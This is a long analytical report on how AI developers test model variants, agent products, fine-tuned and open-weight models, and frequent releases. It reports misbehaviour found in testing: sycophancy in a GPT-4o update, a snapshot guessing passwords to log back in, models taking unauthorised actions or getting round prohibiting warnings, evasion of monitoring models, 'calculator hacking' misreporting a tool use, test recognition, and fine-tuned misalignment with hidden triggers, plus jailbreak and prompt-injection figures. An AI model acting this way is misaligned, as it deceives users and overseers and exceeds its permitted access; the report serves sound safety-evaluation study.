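The later tests support Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 5. If experts found that Mythos 5.1, probably the stronger model in biology, fell short of the threshold, then Opus 5 very likely did too. But those results can't justify the decision Anthropic made in July, because it didn't have them yet.

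Anthropic had much better evidence in cybersecurity. In the ExploitBench benchmark, a model gets five attempts to attack each of 41 known flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser. Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits, compared with 132 for Mythos 5 and 2 for Opus 4.8. The UK AI Security Institute also tested Opus 5. A model can therefore be clearly below the frontier in one domain and level with it in another, so a developer should make the comparison separately for each risk.

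Anthropic once used a cheap set of automated tasks to show that a model lacked dangerous skills in AI research. The tasks could not rule out those skills in Opus 5, which exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of them. On one task it made a piece of code 449 times faster, well above the 300-fold improvement that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Anthropic now relies mainly on the judgement of its own staff, who used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work and found it far from able to replace them. This costs little extra because the staff want to use the model anyway, but outsiders can't easily check their judgement.

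### When lighter testing makes sense

Expert time is scarce, and a developer should spend it where the results could change a decision. The benefit of a test is roughly

chance that the result changes the decision × harm that the better decision avoids

Suppose an expert panel has a 20% chance of changing the decision about a frontier model and a 2% chance of changing it for a weaker one. If the possible harm is the same, the panel's expected benefit is ten times as large for the frontier model. A developer that convened a panel for every release would have to use fewer experts each time or rush them, as Anthropic found when it tested every three months.

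This is a good argument for the rule, and it holds even if Opus 5 was slightly stronger than Mythos 5. Human tests would have changed the decision only if Opus 5 was strong enough to reach CB-2, so the important figure is how far below that threshold Mythos 5 was, which Anthropic doesn't give.

The general index gives a rough idea of how large the gap between the models could have been. The upper end of the range for Opus 5 is 167.3, six points above the central estimate for Mythos 5. The index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130, so Anthropic's best scores have risen by about 1.3 points a month since then. At that rate, six points is four to five months of progress. If Mythos 5 was further than that from the threshold, Anthropic was probably right to save its experts' time. However, the index covers general ability, and a model could improve faster in biology.

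The rule's main weakness is that the developer uses cheap tests to decide whether to run the expensive ones. If automated tests flag 80% of the models that experts would consider dangerous, the other 20% never reach the experts, and the developer never finds out that it missed them. Anthropic warns that its automated biology tests "may not capture the risk posed by improvements in general capabilities". But for Opus 5, it used those tests and three runs of an unscaled experiment to decide against human testing.

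A developer can check for this by occasionally giving the full human tests to a model that its rule would exempt. If the experts find nothing new, the developer has evidence that the cheap tests are good at identifying which models need full testing. In its framework, OpenAI promises something similar, with periodic deep dives to validate its automated tests.

Small changes that add up over several releases are easier to deal with. The developer can measure each release against the last model that had the full set of human tests, and decide in advance how large the total change may become before it repeats them. A time limit for repeating the tests is also useful, because people find better ways to use existing models. Opus 5 raises little concern on this point because biologists had also tested Mythos 5, which came out only weeks earlier.

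A model's capability is a poor guide to its behaviour. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored worse than the more capable Opus 5 on Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and OpenAI's Sol improperly worked around obstacles far more often than the more capable Astra. Developers therefore have no reason to skip tests for misbehaviour just because a model is below the frontier. Anthropic didn't skip them for Opus 5, whose alignment assessment included that audit, monitoring of internal use and tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

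Those tests found problems that a comparison of capabilities would have missed. Opus 5 often stated answers confidently when it was unsure, and made up facts slightly more often than Opus 4.8 even though it was more accurate overall. An intermediate snapshot that was accidentally logged out of a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

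An update can also make a model behave worse without making it noticeably more capable. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) explains what went wrong. OpenAI had already made several large updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since its launch a year earlier. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users tend to prefer agreeable answers, so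 training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable than is good for them.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, checked for harmful answers and had experienced staff talk to the model. It also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The automated results looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it.

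None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet included that work in its release process. Some staff who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

More of the same tests probably wouldn't have helped. The trial with users could even have made the problem harder to see, because it measured whether people liked a model that had learned to please them. The best warning came from the informal conversations, but OpenAI gave them less weight than the figures.

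A trigger rule based on dangerous capabilities would have missed the problem too. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised ten days before the update, tracks risks from biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The revision removed persuasion from the list. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune that OpenAI might now deal with persuasion through its guidelines on model behaviour and use. The GPT-4o update shows that such guidelines need their own release tests.

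After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence came from conversations rather than measurements. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process, let some users try new versions early and comment on them, and announce even subtle updates.

In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI still says that many risks from harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, are best addressed by measures such as monitoring rather than by testing the model before deployment. Feedback after the April 2025 release revealed the model's flattery within days, but by then ChatGPT's users had already received that version, and some of them used it for personal advice.

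## Testing the variants and products built on one model

OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery with a new system prompt, which changed the model's behaviour without changing its weights. OpenAI later noted that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model less than further training does. A developer can make many such changes to a model it has already tested, and each one creates another product configuration it could test.

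### Counting the configurations

Suppose a developer offers one model with five effort settings, three system prompts (none, one for a chat product and one for a coding product) and four sets of tools (none, web search, a computer, or both). The developer can also turn safeguards on or off, and the model can follow one line of reasoning or several at once. That makes 5 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 240 configurations. A full pass of the newer tests priced earlier costs $9,754, so testing every configuration would cost about $2.3 million for a single set of weights.

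The developer could instead start from one configuration and change one setting at a time. This takes 12 full passes and costs about $117,000, but it misses effects that appear only when two settings change together, such as a model using web search well only at high effort. A well-chosen set of 20 configurations can include every pair of settings for about $195,000.

It is cheaper still to start from what each test is for:

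| Question | Configuration to test |
|---|---|
| What could the model help someone do? | Safeguards off, all tools, and the effort setting that did best in a cheap trial |
| How does it treat ordinary users? | Each product as shipped, at its default effort |
| What will other companies' products be built on? | The programming interface with no system prompt |
| Do the safeguards work? | Each product as shipped, with testers trying to get round the safeguards |

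In the example, this leaves four configurations that need serious testing: one for capability, the two products, and the bare programming interface. A full pass on each would cost about $39,000.

For GPT-5, OpenAI ran its dangerous-capability tests at the highest verbosity it had trained into the model, which was above the "high" setting that customers could select. When testing behaviour, OpenAI often goes beyond the shipped product. For example, it tested GPT-5.5 Instant without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model itself behaved well enough.

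A model sometimes performs better at a setting with less reasoning. LinuxArena tests whether a model can do something without a monitoring model noticing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22% of the time with reasoning off and 13.9% with it on, perhaps because reasoning gives the monitor more to read. A developer that tested only with reasoning on would have underestimated this ability.

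Small changes to the test software can also affect scores. On ExploitBench, the set of browser flaws mentioned earlier, Mythos 5.1 reached an average of 11.80 of 16 attack stages in a single uninterrupted attempt. The average rose to 12.61 when the software prompted it to continue each time it stopped early.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the settings used to test them. GPT-6 Sol, released in September 2026, is a cheaper model in the same family as Astra and is separate from GPT-5.6 Sol. On the hacking test ExploitGym, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Sol did better than GPT-5.6 Sol when both produced a similar amount of text. But GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher maximum score, 30.3% against 22.1%, which it reached by producing much more text. The maximum score is more relevant for someone worried about a well-funded attacker.

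### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share their weights, so Anthropic had to decide which to use for each test. It used Mythos 5.1 to measure what the underlying model can do, and Fable 5.1 to match what the public gets.

The catastrophic-risk tests, except for some of the biology tests, therefore used Mythos 5.1, as did the standard tests of harmful requests. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did. Like Opus 5, it did better with the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt. A company that builds a product on the API doesn't get those instructions and would have to write its own.

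For cybersecurity, Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 with all safeguards off and published no capability scores for Fable 5.1. Fable screens every conversation in two stages. A probe first checks the model's internal activity for signs of hacking, and a separate model then decides whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers blocked requests. These filters triggered consistently on all the hacking tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks.

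The configurations differ greatly. Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser, so a reader who looked only at that figure would badly overestimate what a Fable user can do. But Anthropic's conclusion holds only where the filters activate. Fable lets everyone look for flaws in source code, and users doing this get the new model rather than Opus 4.8. This probably adds little risk, because Opus 5 was already on general sale and also let users look for these flaws. In a test on open-source software, Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials and Opus 5 in 79.4%.

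Anthropic also applies results from one configuration to the other. It ran its automated alignment assessment on Mythos 5, the previous model of this class, and wrote that Fable 5's alignment "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. That is reasonable for conversations in which the filters don't intervene. When the filters route a request to an Opus model, the response comes from different weights, so the assessment of Mythos 5 doesn't apply.

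The filters can also change after release. Anthropic later revised the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to describe a new safeguard that passes requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. Earlier tests of Fable 5 on such requests would no longer show how the product responds, even though the weights are the same.

### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive option for difficult tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only the Thinking version.

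Two researchers publicly criticized OpenAI for releasing Pro with no system card and no published safety tests. They argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several kinds of work that matter for catastrophic risk, including biological research and hacking operations. They acknowledged that OpenAI might have tested it internally, but thought any such tests were probably less thorough than those in the Thinking system card.

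The researchers had noticed the problem by accident when, while evaluating another model, they ran a set of biology questions on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. The mistake cost $6,000, and the scores were surprisingly high. On questions about scientific figures, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released eight weeks later, did with them. The researchers therefore guessed that for about two months the strongest system available for some sensitive biology had no published safety results.

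They didn't think GPT-5.4 Pro was likely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI filters dangerous requests. They complained that outsiders, who use these results to judge how quickly dangerous abilities are growing, were now judging from the weaker version.

Others replied that Pro is not a separate model. It probably has the same weights as Thinking, with software around it that produces several lines of reasoning and picks the best. On this view, a developer that has shown that the underlying model is safe with any software around it, including an attacker's, does not need to test its own software separately. OpenAI had taken a similar position on o3-pro in 2025, when it referred readers to the o3 system card because the underlying model was the same.

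The two researchers then corrected their post. They accepted that Pro was probably Thinking with extra computation, and that "best system" would have been more accurate than "best model". They also acknowledged that others had made the same complaint about o3-pro. They kept their main recommendation that a team of one to three people at an existing organisation should test such releases quickly and independently, and expected cost to be the main obstacle.

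The reply is right in principle, but it holds only if the original tests use as much computation as Pro does and equally good software, which is a demanding requirement. In the Thinking card, OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound that different software or longer runs could exceed.

One of those results was also close to the expert baseline. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored above the 80% baseline if every refusal counted as correct, and below it if refusals were left out. Extra computation could plausibly have pushed Pro over the baseline. That wouldn't have changed the safeguards, because OpenAI already treated the model as having High capability in biology, but outsiders would have learned something about the trend.

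A critic of the o3-pro release suggested that when a developer skips tests because it expects similar results, it should say so. OpenAI could do this in a sentence or two.

### OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 and GPT-5.5

For GPT-5, OpenAI applied the ordinary model's safety results to the Pro mode, except in biology, where it tested Pro mode separately. OpenAI said this was because parallel computation can raise scores on some tests and gpt-5-thinking was already near the High threshold.

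OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published seven weeks after the GPT-5.4 release, makes this exception a general rule. OpenAI still "generally" treats the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro, but it tests Pro separately where it judges that the Pro setting could "materially impact the relevant risks or appropriate safeguards posture".

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
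|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge for biological weapons | Below the 80% expert baseline, not counting refusals | 81.67% |
| General biochemistry, compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking | Up 1.35 points | Up 8.29 points |
| Exploiting flaws in web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Professional hacking puzzles | So high that the test had lost its value | Not run, for that reason |

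The ordinary model was a poor proxy for Pro on both biology tests, which supports the critics but also supports OpenAI's decision to test Pro separately there. In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz considers this selective approach fine in most cases.

The remaining weakness is that OpenAI decides before it has the results where the extra computation might matter. It reasonably omitted the hacking puzzles, because the ordinary model has nearly mastered them and they can't show how much better Pro is. But that leaves a gap in the evidence about Pro, which only a harder test could fill.

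### Evidence that results carry over

A Pro mode that makes extra attempts at a task benefits only if it can tell which attempt worked. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hacking task on each independent attempt. Over eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Identifying the successful attempt is easy when the product can check whether a program broke into a system, but hard when the answer is an untested laboratory plan.

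The same arithmetic applies to refusals. If each attempt has a 1% chance of containing a harmful answer, eight attempts have a 7.7% chance of producing at least one. A selector that scores cautious answers higher would discard the harmful one, while a selector that scores detailed answers higher might choose it. A developer that knows how its selector works can check by running a few hundred harmful requests through both modes.

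The most useful evidence about capability is a curve of scores against computation. If the curve has flattened by the highest setting tested, more computation probably won't add much. If it is still rising, the ordinary model's result is only a minimum for what more computation could achieve. The UK AI Security Institute gave GPT-5.5 up to 100 million tokens for each attempt at its longest hacking exercises, and OpenAI reports that performance was still improving at that limit.

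The case for applying the ordinary model's result to a variant weakens as the ordinary model gets closer to a threshold, so a planner should also compare the variant's likely gain with the distance to the nearest threshold. OpenAI had decided in advance that a 30-point rise in biochemistry would call for further investigation, and Pro's gain of 8.29 points was well below that. On the practical-knowledge test, a much smaller gain was enough to cross the threshold.

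### Smaller siblings of Astra

A smaller model in the same family has different weights, so a developer has less reason to assume that it behaves like the main model. On 22 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models in the Astra family. A week later it launched dots, always-on agents that run on Astra itself. OpenAI added an appendix to the Astra system card for each launch. The table shows which tests it repeated.

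| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests and jailbreaks | Repeated | Repeated | Relies on Astra's results |
| Instructions hidden in emails or web pages | Repeated | Repeated | New tests, including human red teaming |
| Alignment tests | Repeated | Repeated | Some repeated, some adapted, three new |
| Simulation of internal coding work | Repeated | Not reported | Not reported |
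| Control over its own written reasoning | Repeated | Omitted, as in earlier cards | Relies on Astra's results |
| Evading monitors | Repeated | Not reported | Repeated with a 30-minute time budget |
| Biology, High threshold | Repeated | Repeated | Relies on Astra's results |
| Biology, Critical threshold | Repeated | Not required | Relies on Astra's results |
| Hacking ability | Repeated | Repeated | Relies on Astra's results |
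| AI research ability | Repeated | Repeated | Not reported |

OpenAI repeated most of the automated tests for Sol and Luna. On a fixed set of jailbreaks seeking the most severe biological help, Astra refused 98.2% of the time, Sol 81.3% and Luna 73.0%, compared with 10.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures exclude the filters around the product. Without a separate test of Luna, Astra's result would have suggested that fewer than 2% of these attacks would succeed against it, but 27% did.

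Sol also behaved worse than Astra on one alignment test. During a web-browsing task, the model can find a message board where apparent fellow agents encourage it to take unauthorised actions. In runs where they found the board, Astra and Sol tried to communicate about equally often (27% and 26%), but Sol took unauthorised actions in 11% of those runs and Astra in none. Luna neither tried to communicate nor took unauthorised actions.

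OpenAI didn't test Luna against the Critical threshold in biology because it had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all four tests for the High threshold. This is a sensible way to save money, but a model that scores lower than a related model on one kind of test may score higher on another. The High tests mostly cover laboratory problems, while the Critical tests require a model to predict how biological sequences will behave. On two of the four Critical tests, Sol scored very slightly higher than Astra.

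The GPT-5 models showed a clearer reversal. In simulated network attacks without hints, gpt-5-thinking solved none of the scenarios, while the smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved one in two of its 30 attempts. With hints, the smaller model was also the first to complete a harder scenario based on an online shop. OpenAI thought the larger model probably did worse because it typically worked for a shorter time. Neither model came close to OpenAI's threshold for serious risk, but a developer that tested only the larger one would have missed the family's best result.

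The biggest saving for Sol and Luna seems to have come from less outside testing. Four private organisations tested Astra for jailbreaks, and SecureBio, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute also tested it. OpenAI reports no comparable outside tests for Sol or Luna. It gave both models the safeguards it had designed for their GPT-5.6 predecessors, reasoning that they fall into the same risk categories.

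### Dots, an agent product on the same weights

Dots use the same weights as Astra, so OpenAI focused its testing on what the product adds. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can work for long periods without being asked, and reads whatever arrives in its user's email and other connected apps.

OpenAI reran several alignment tests with simulated time budgets ranging from four minutes to a year. One test measures whether the model tries to get round a warning that prohibits an action. Astra did so in 17.4% of runs at its maximum reasoning setting, in 17.2% with a budget of four minutes and in 15.0% with a year. More time didn't appear to make the problem worse, though OpenAI cautions that Astra may have put less work into the tasks when it had a year.

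To test how dots handle hostile emails, OpenAI sent them 50,000 simulated messages in 100 runs. Of those messages, 16,600 were attacks, and none succeeded. Human testers, however, found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the instructions on when a dot must ask its user, then retested some of the scenarios.

On the message board, dots behaved better than Astra, the model they run on, and their instructions appear to matter a great deal. Astra had often tried to talk to other agents there, but dots never engaged with the board. Their instructions discourage contact with outside agents unless the user asks for it.

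The most useful results came from tests that OpenAI wrote for the product. One test gives a dot a first task, then five or ten related tasks, then a last one. The dot's permissions often change along the way without notice. No run led to a severe breach, but moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, rose from 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between to 19.7% with ten. Astra's original tests could not have revealed this because they didn't involve long chains of tasks. OpenAI publishes no figure for longer chains, though someone who leaves a dot running for weeks will give it far more than ten tasks.

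OpenAI reused Astra's capability results for biology and hacking. This loses little information about hacking, because Astra is already at Critical, the highest level OpenAI defines. In biology, Astra is at High, which is below Critical, so an agent that works for days and delegates to other agents could in principle get closer to the Critical threshold than Astra did in its tests. Rerunning the four Critical tests in the dots software would have settled the question at fairly low cost.

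### Models that customers fine-tune, and open weights

A developer knows about its own products, but it may not know about every variant that others make. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, and others publish the weights so that anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.5 card that additional fine-tuning could bring out behaviour beyond what it observed in its tests.

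In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. A customer could cause something similar with careless training data and never notice, because the customer would probably test only the task the model was meant to learn. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt, and rerunning the developer's ordinary safety tests would probably not reveal that behavior.

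When the fine-tuned weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can test them, and only the developer has both access to the weights and the original test set. But testing every version fully can be too expensive. If 10,000 customers each train one model, a full pass on every model would cost about $98 million, while a $50 set of automated questions would cost $500,000. The developer could run the $50 set on all of them and look more closely at any model whose answers differ greatly from the original model's. The customer is better placed to test the finished product, since it knows the system prompt, the tools and the users.

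The developer of an open-weight model may never learn that a particular version exists. The developer's filters and monitoring don't come with the weights, and it can't recall a copy if a later test goes badly. It therefore has to test before release what a hostile user might do afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the company's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, which OpenAI rated below its High threshold. This is much better evidence than a test of the model's refusals, although it is limited to the training methods that OpenAI had in 2025.

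A developer can also try to make the weights harder to misuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models then resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far more than models protected only after pretraining. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so an open model connected to a search tool needs a separate test. Often, only the company or person who connects the tool can run that test.

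## Running tests when releases come every few weeks

A single release can include all the variants described so far, and the next release may bring a new set within weeks. The table lists the main language models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released in 2026, up to late November. The numbers in brackets are days since the same company's previous release.

| Month | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
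|---|---|---|---|
| February | 5: Opus 4.6; 17: Sonnet 4.6 (12) | 5: GPT-5.3-Codex | 19: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| March | None | 3: GPT-5.3 Instant (26); 5: GPT-5.4 (2); 17: GPT-5.4 mini and nano (12) | 3: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (12) |
| April | 7: Mythos Preview (49); 16: Opus 4.7 (9) | 23: GPT-5.5 (37) | None |
| May | 28: Opus 4.8 (42) | 5: new Instant model (12) | 19: Gemini 3.5 Flash (77) |
| June | 9: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (12); 30: Sonnet 5 (21) | None | None |
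| July | 24: Opus 5 (24) | 9: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna (65) | 21: Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (63) |
| August | None | 7: GPT-5.6 Cyber (29) | 13: Gemini 3.7 Flash (23) |
| September | 1: Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (39); 22: Opus 5.5 (21); 28: Sonnet 5.5 (6) | 3: GPT-6 Astra (27); 22: GPT-6 Sol and Luna (19); 29: GPT-6.1 Sol (7) | 2: Gemini 3.8 Flash (20) |
| October | 7: Haiku 5.5 (9) | 26: GPT-6.1 Terra (27) | 13: Gemini 4 Argon (41) |
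| November | 9: Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (33) | 5: GPT-6 Cyber (10); 17: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (12) | None |

Most of the dates come from Anthropic's *Release notes*, OpenAI's *Changelog* and Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. OpenAI's later dates come from endoflife.date, which tracks software versions. Google's dates show when it last published or updated each card, so some of its models may have come out earlier. Mythos Preview never went on general sale, but Anthropic published a 244-page system card for it on 7 April, according to *Overview*, a guide to that card.

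On average, Anthropic released something every 23 days, OpenAI every 22 and Google every 39. Someone testing all three companies' models would have faced a new release about every nine days.

At this pace, a developer has to start assessing one model before it has finished assessing the previous one. The number of assessments running at once is roughly the length of an assessment divided by the time between releases. If an assessment takes six weeks and releases come every three, the developer needs enough people and computers for two at a time. Releases also tend to bunch. If Anthropic had needed six weeks for each of its autumn models, it would have been assessing four of them at once in the last days of August.

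The table also leaves out changes to models already on sale. OpenAI offers developers an alias that always points to the current ChatGPT model. Between February and August, it moved this alias to a new snapshot five times without announcing a new model name. It also fixed an image-handling bug in GPT-5.4 eight days after releasing the model. OpenAI told customers that no action was required, but anyone who had already run image tests on GPT-5.4 would have had to rerun them to get current scores.

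### Keeping scores comparable

Each time a developer changes a test, rerunning it on *m* older models for comparison costs another *p* × *r* × *m*, where *p* is again the price of one run and *r* the number of repeats. For example, if five older models each cost as much to run as Opus 5.5, rerunning an updated version of the $8,708 index described earlier once on each would add about $43,500.

The virology test that Anthropic updated for Mythos 5.1 shows what can go wrong without these reruns:

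| Model | Old version of the test | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Mythos 5.1 | Not reported | 0.58 |

If Anthropic had compared the new model's 0.58 with the old scores, Mythos 5.1 would have appeared slightly better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. The rerun reversed both comparisons. The differences are small, but a developer looking for a trend across releases could easily mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

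Rerunning only one older model and applying its score change to the others wouldn't have worked here. Opus 5 lost four points on the new version, and subtracting four points from Mythos 5's old score would have given 0.52, seven points below its actual score on the new version. The update let the test use newer models' effort settings, and there is no reason to expect every model to benefit equally from that.

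A change in scoring costs less to handle than a change in the questions if the developer has saved the models' answers. Longer answers tend to score higher on HealthBench, a test of health questions, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length. On the original version of HealthBench, GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment, but Astra leads 58.3 to 56.5 after it. OpenAI can apply such an adjustment to saved answers without running either model again.

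OpenAI had to correct some of Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the test. The wrong scores were in the system card for 19 days, from its publication on 3 September until OpenAI replaced them on 22 September. The card's change log also records that on 9 September, OpenAI rewrote its account of how often Astra reasons about the way it will be graded or monitored, and removed a chart comparing models because it might confuse readers.

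OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests by the time it released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September. It put Astra's results on the updated tests in the appendix about the two new models and left the original results in the main part of the card. The appendix results are therefore the ones to use when comparing Sol with Astra. OpenAI also warns in the card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the latest ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change over time.

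Outside testers may not be able to rerun an old model. endoflife.date lists GPT-5.3 Chat as released on 3 March and shut down on 10 August, and gives 11 December as the shutdown date for GPT-5. OpenAI can keep the weights and test them later, but an outside tester who changes a test after the shutdown can't get the old model's score on the new version. It therefore makes sense to run an updated test on a model before the developer withdraws it.

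### Automated tests for each release

Developers keep up mainly by automating tests. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) describes some of the tests it ran on Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5:

| Test | Size |
|---|---|
| Even-handedness on political topics | 1,350 pairs of requests in two settings |
| Misleading behaviour | About 4,100 simulated sessions |
| Election questions | 600 requests in two settings |
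| Harmful and permitted security requests to a coding agent | 122 requests, ten times each |
| Harmful tasks on a computer | 112 tasks |
| Attacks hidden in material the agent reads | 54 scenarios, 200 times each |

Running all of these on one model would take nearly 23,000 requests, tasks or sessions. People could hardly run that many by hand every three weeks. With automated tests, releasing twice as often roughly doubles the computing bill. Staff time should grow more slowly, since people mainly need to maintain the software and look into surprising results.

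Anthropic also saves work by releasing models from one family close together. It released Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 within 15 days and used its conclusions about Opus to help assess the other two. Because Opus did not cross Anthropic's higher threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic concluded that Sonnet and Haiku didn't either. Sonnet scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general capability index, just below Opus's 169.12.

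The order of release matters for this approach. Anthropic assessed its strongest 5.5 model first, so it had a recent upper bound for the others. A developer that releases its smallest model first can compare that model only with older model families, and may have to assess the larger model before knowing whether the comparison was useful.

Anthropic ran only automated biology tests on Haiku 5.5 because the model was not at the frontier. In one part of a test, Haiku predicted the properties of RNA sequences better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did. But it had trouble using those predictions to design new sequences, and it also struggled with longer research tasks. Given these weaknesses, Anthropic's conclusion that Haiku is less dangerous is plausible.

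### Predicting behaviour from past conversations

A standard set of test questions can show whether one model behaves better than another, but it poorly predicts how often a fault will occur in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, proposes using real conversations instead. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company applies the method, which it calls Deployment Simulation.

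To predict how a new model will behave after release, OpenAI takes recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It removes identifying information and replaces the old model's answer with one from the new model. It then checks the new answers for undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing sexual content that its policies prohibit. If 10 of 100,000 answers have a certain fault, OpenAI predicts roughly that rate after release. It can later check the prediction against real use.

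OpenAI only has to set up the system once. It can then reuse conversations and graders for each release, and look for more kinds of failure by running more conversations. This suits a developer with plenty of computing power but too few staff to write new tests every few weeks.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It recorded predictions in advance for 20 kinds of behaviour in GPT-5.4 Thinking. It made predictions for earlier models in the GPT-5 series after their release, which is weaker evidence because the researchers could already have known the outcomes.

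The median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would be 15 or about 6.7. Half of the errors were larger, and the worst could be roughly ten times as large. The Decoder reports that the method correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common 92% of the time.

With errors of this size, the method is most useful for detecting large changes. If a fault currently occurs in 10 of 100,000 answers, a prediction of 12 for the next model means little. A prediction of 60 should worry the developer, but OpenAI acknowledges that occasional large errors make it hard to know whether such a jump is real. The developer would need to read the answers before deciding whether to delay a release.

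To find out where the errors came from, OpenAI simulated a model it had already released and compared the results with that model's real conversations. Because the model was the same, any differences showed how faithfully the simulation reproduced the product. OpenAI found that flaws in the simulation accounted for much of the error, especially in the worst cases. This is encouraging because a developer can improve its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

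The method also made tests harder for models to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test, the model classified 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests. For traditional tests such as SWE-bench, the figure was almost 100%. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore be more likely to behave in the simulation as it does in real use.

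OpenAI also looked for faults it had not listed in advance. In the period it studied, it found only one new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations. In this behavior, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator but presented this to the user as a search. OpenAI says an automated review of simulated conversations would have found the problem before release. One case is too few to show how reliably the method finds new problems, but someone writing a test by hand might never have thought of this one.

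Simulating an agent is harder because the agent may need to change files or use websites. Repeating these actions on real systems could cause damage, and the systems may have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI instead has another language model imitate the tools' responses. It gives that model a copy of the code as it was during that conversation, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to connected services.

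OpenAI checked the realism of this set-up by asking a model to tell simulated work from real work. Simulated work initially passed as real in 11.6% of comparisons, which rose to 49.5% with the extra information, close to the 50% expected if the model couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI then used 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 agents to simulate their use of GPT-5.5.

Developers still need separate tests for rare, severe harm. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A run of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million, but a product that answers 100 million messages a day would produce about ten such failures daily.

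The simulation also regenerates only one response at a time, so it would be unlikely to reveal a problem like the one in dots, which broke more rules as the chain of tasks grew longer. A new product can also change what people ask for, and old conversations cannot fully reflect that. Frequent releases help a little because the available conversations are only a few weeks old, and OpenAI found that recent data gave better predictions.

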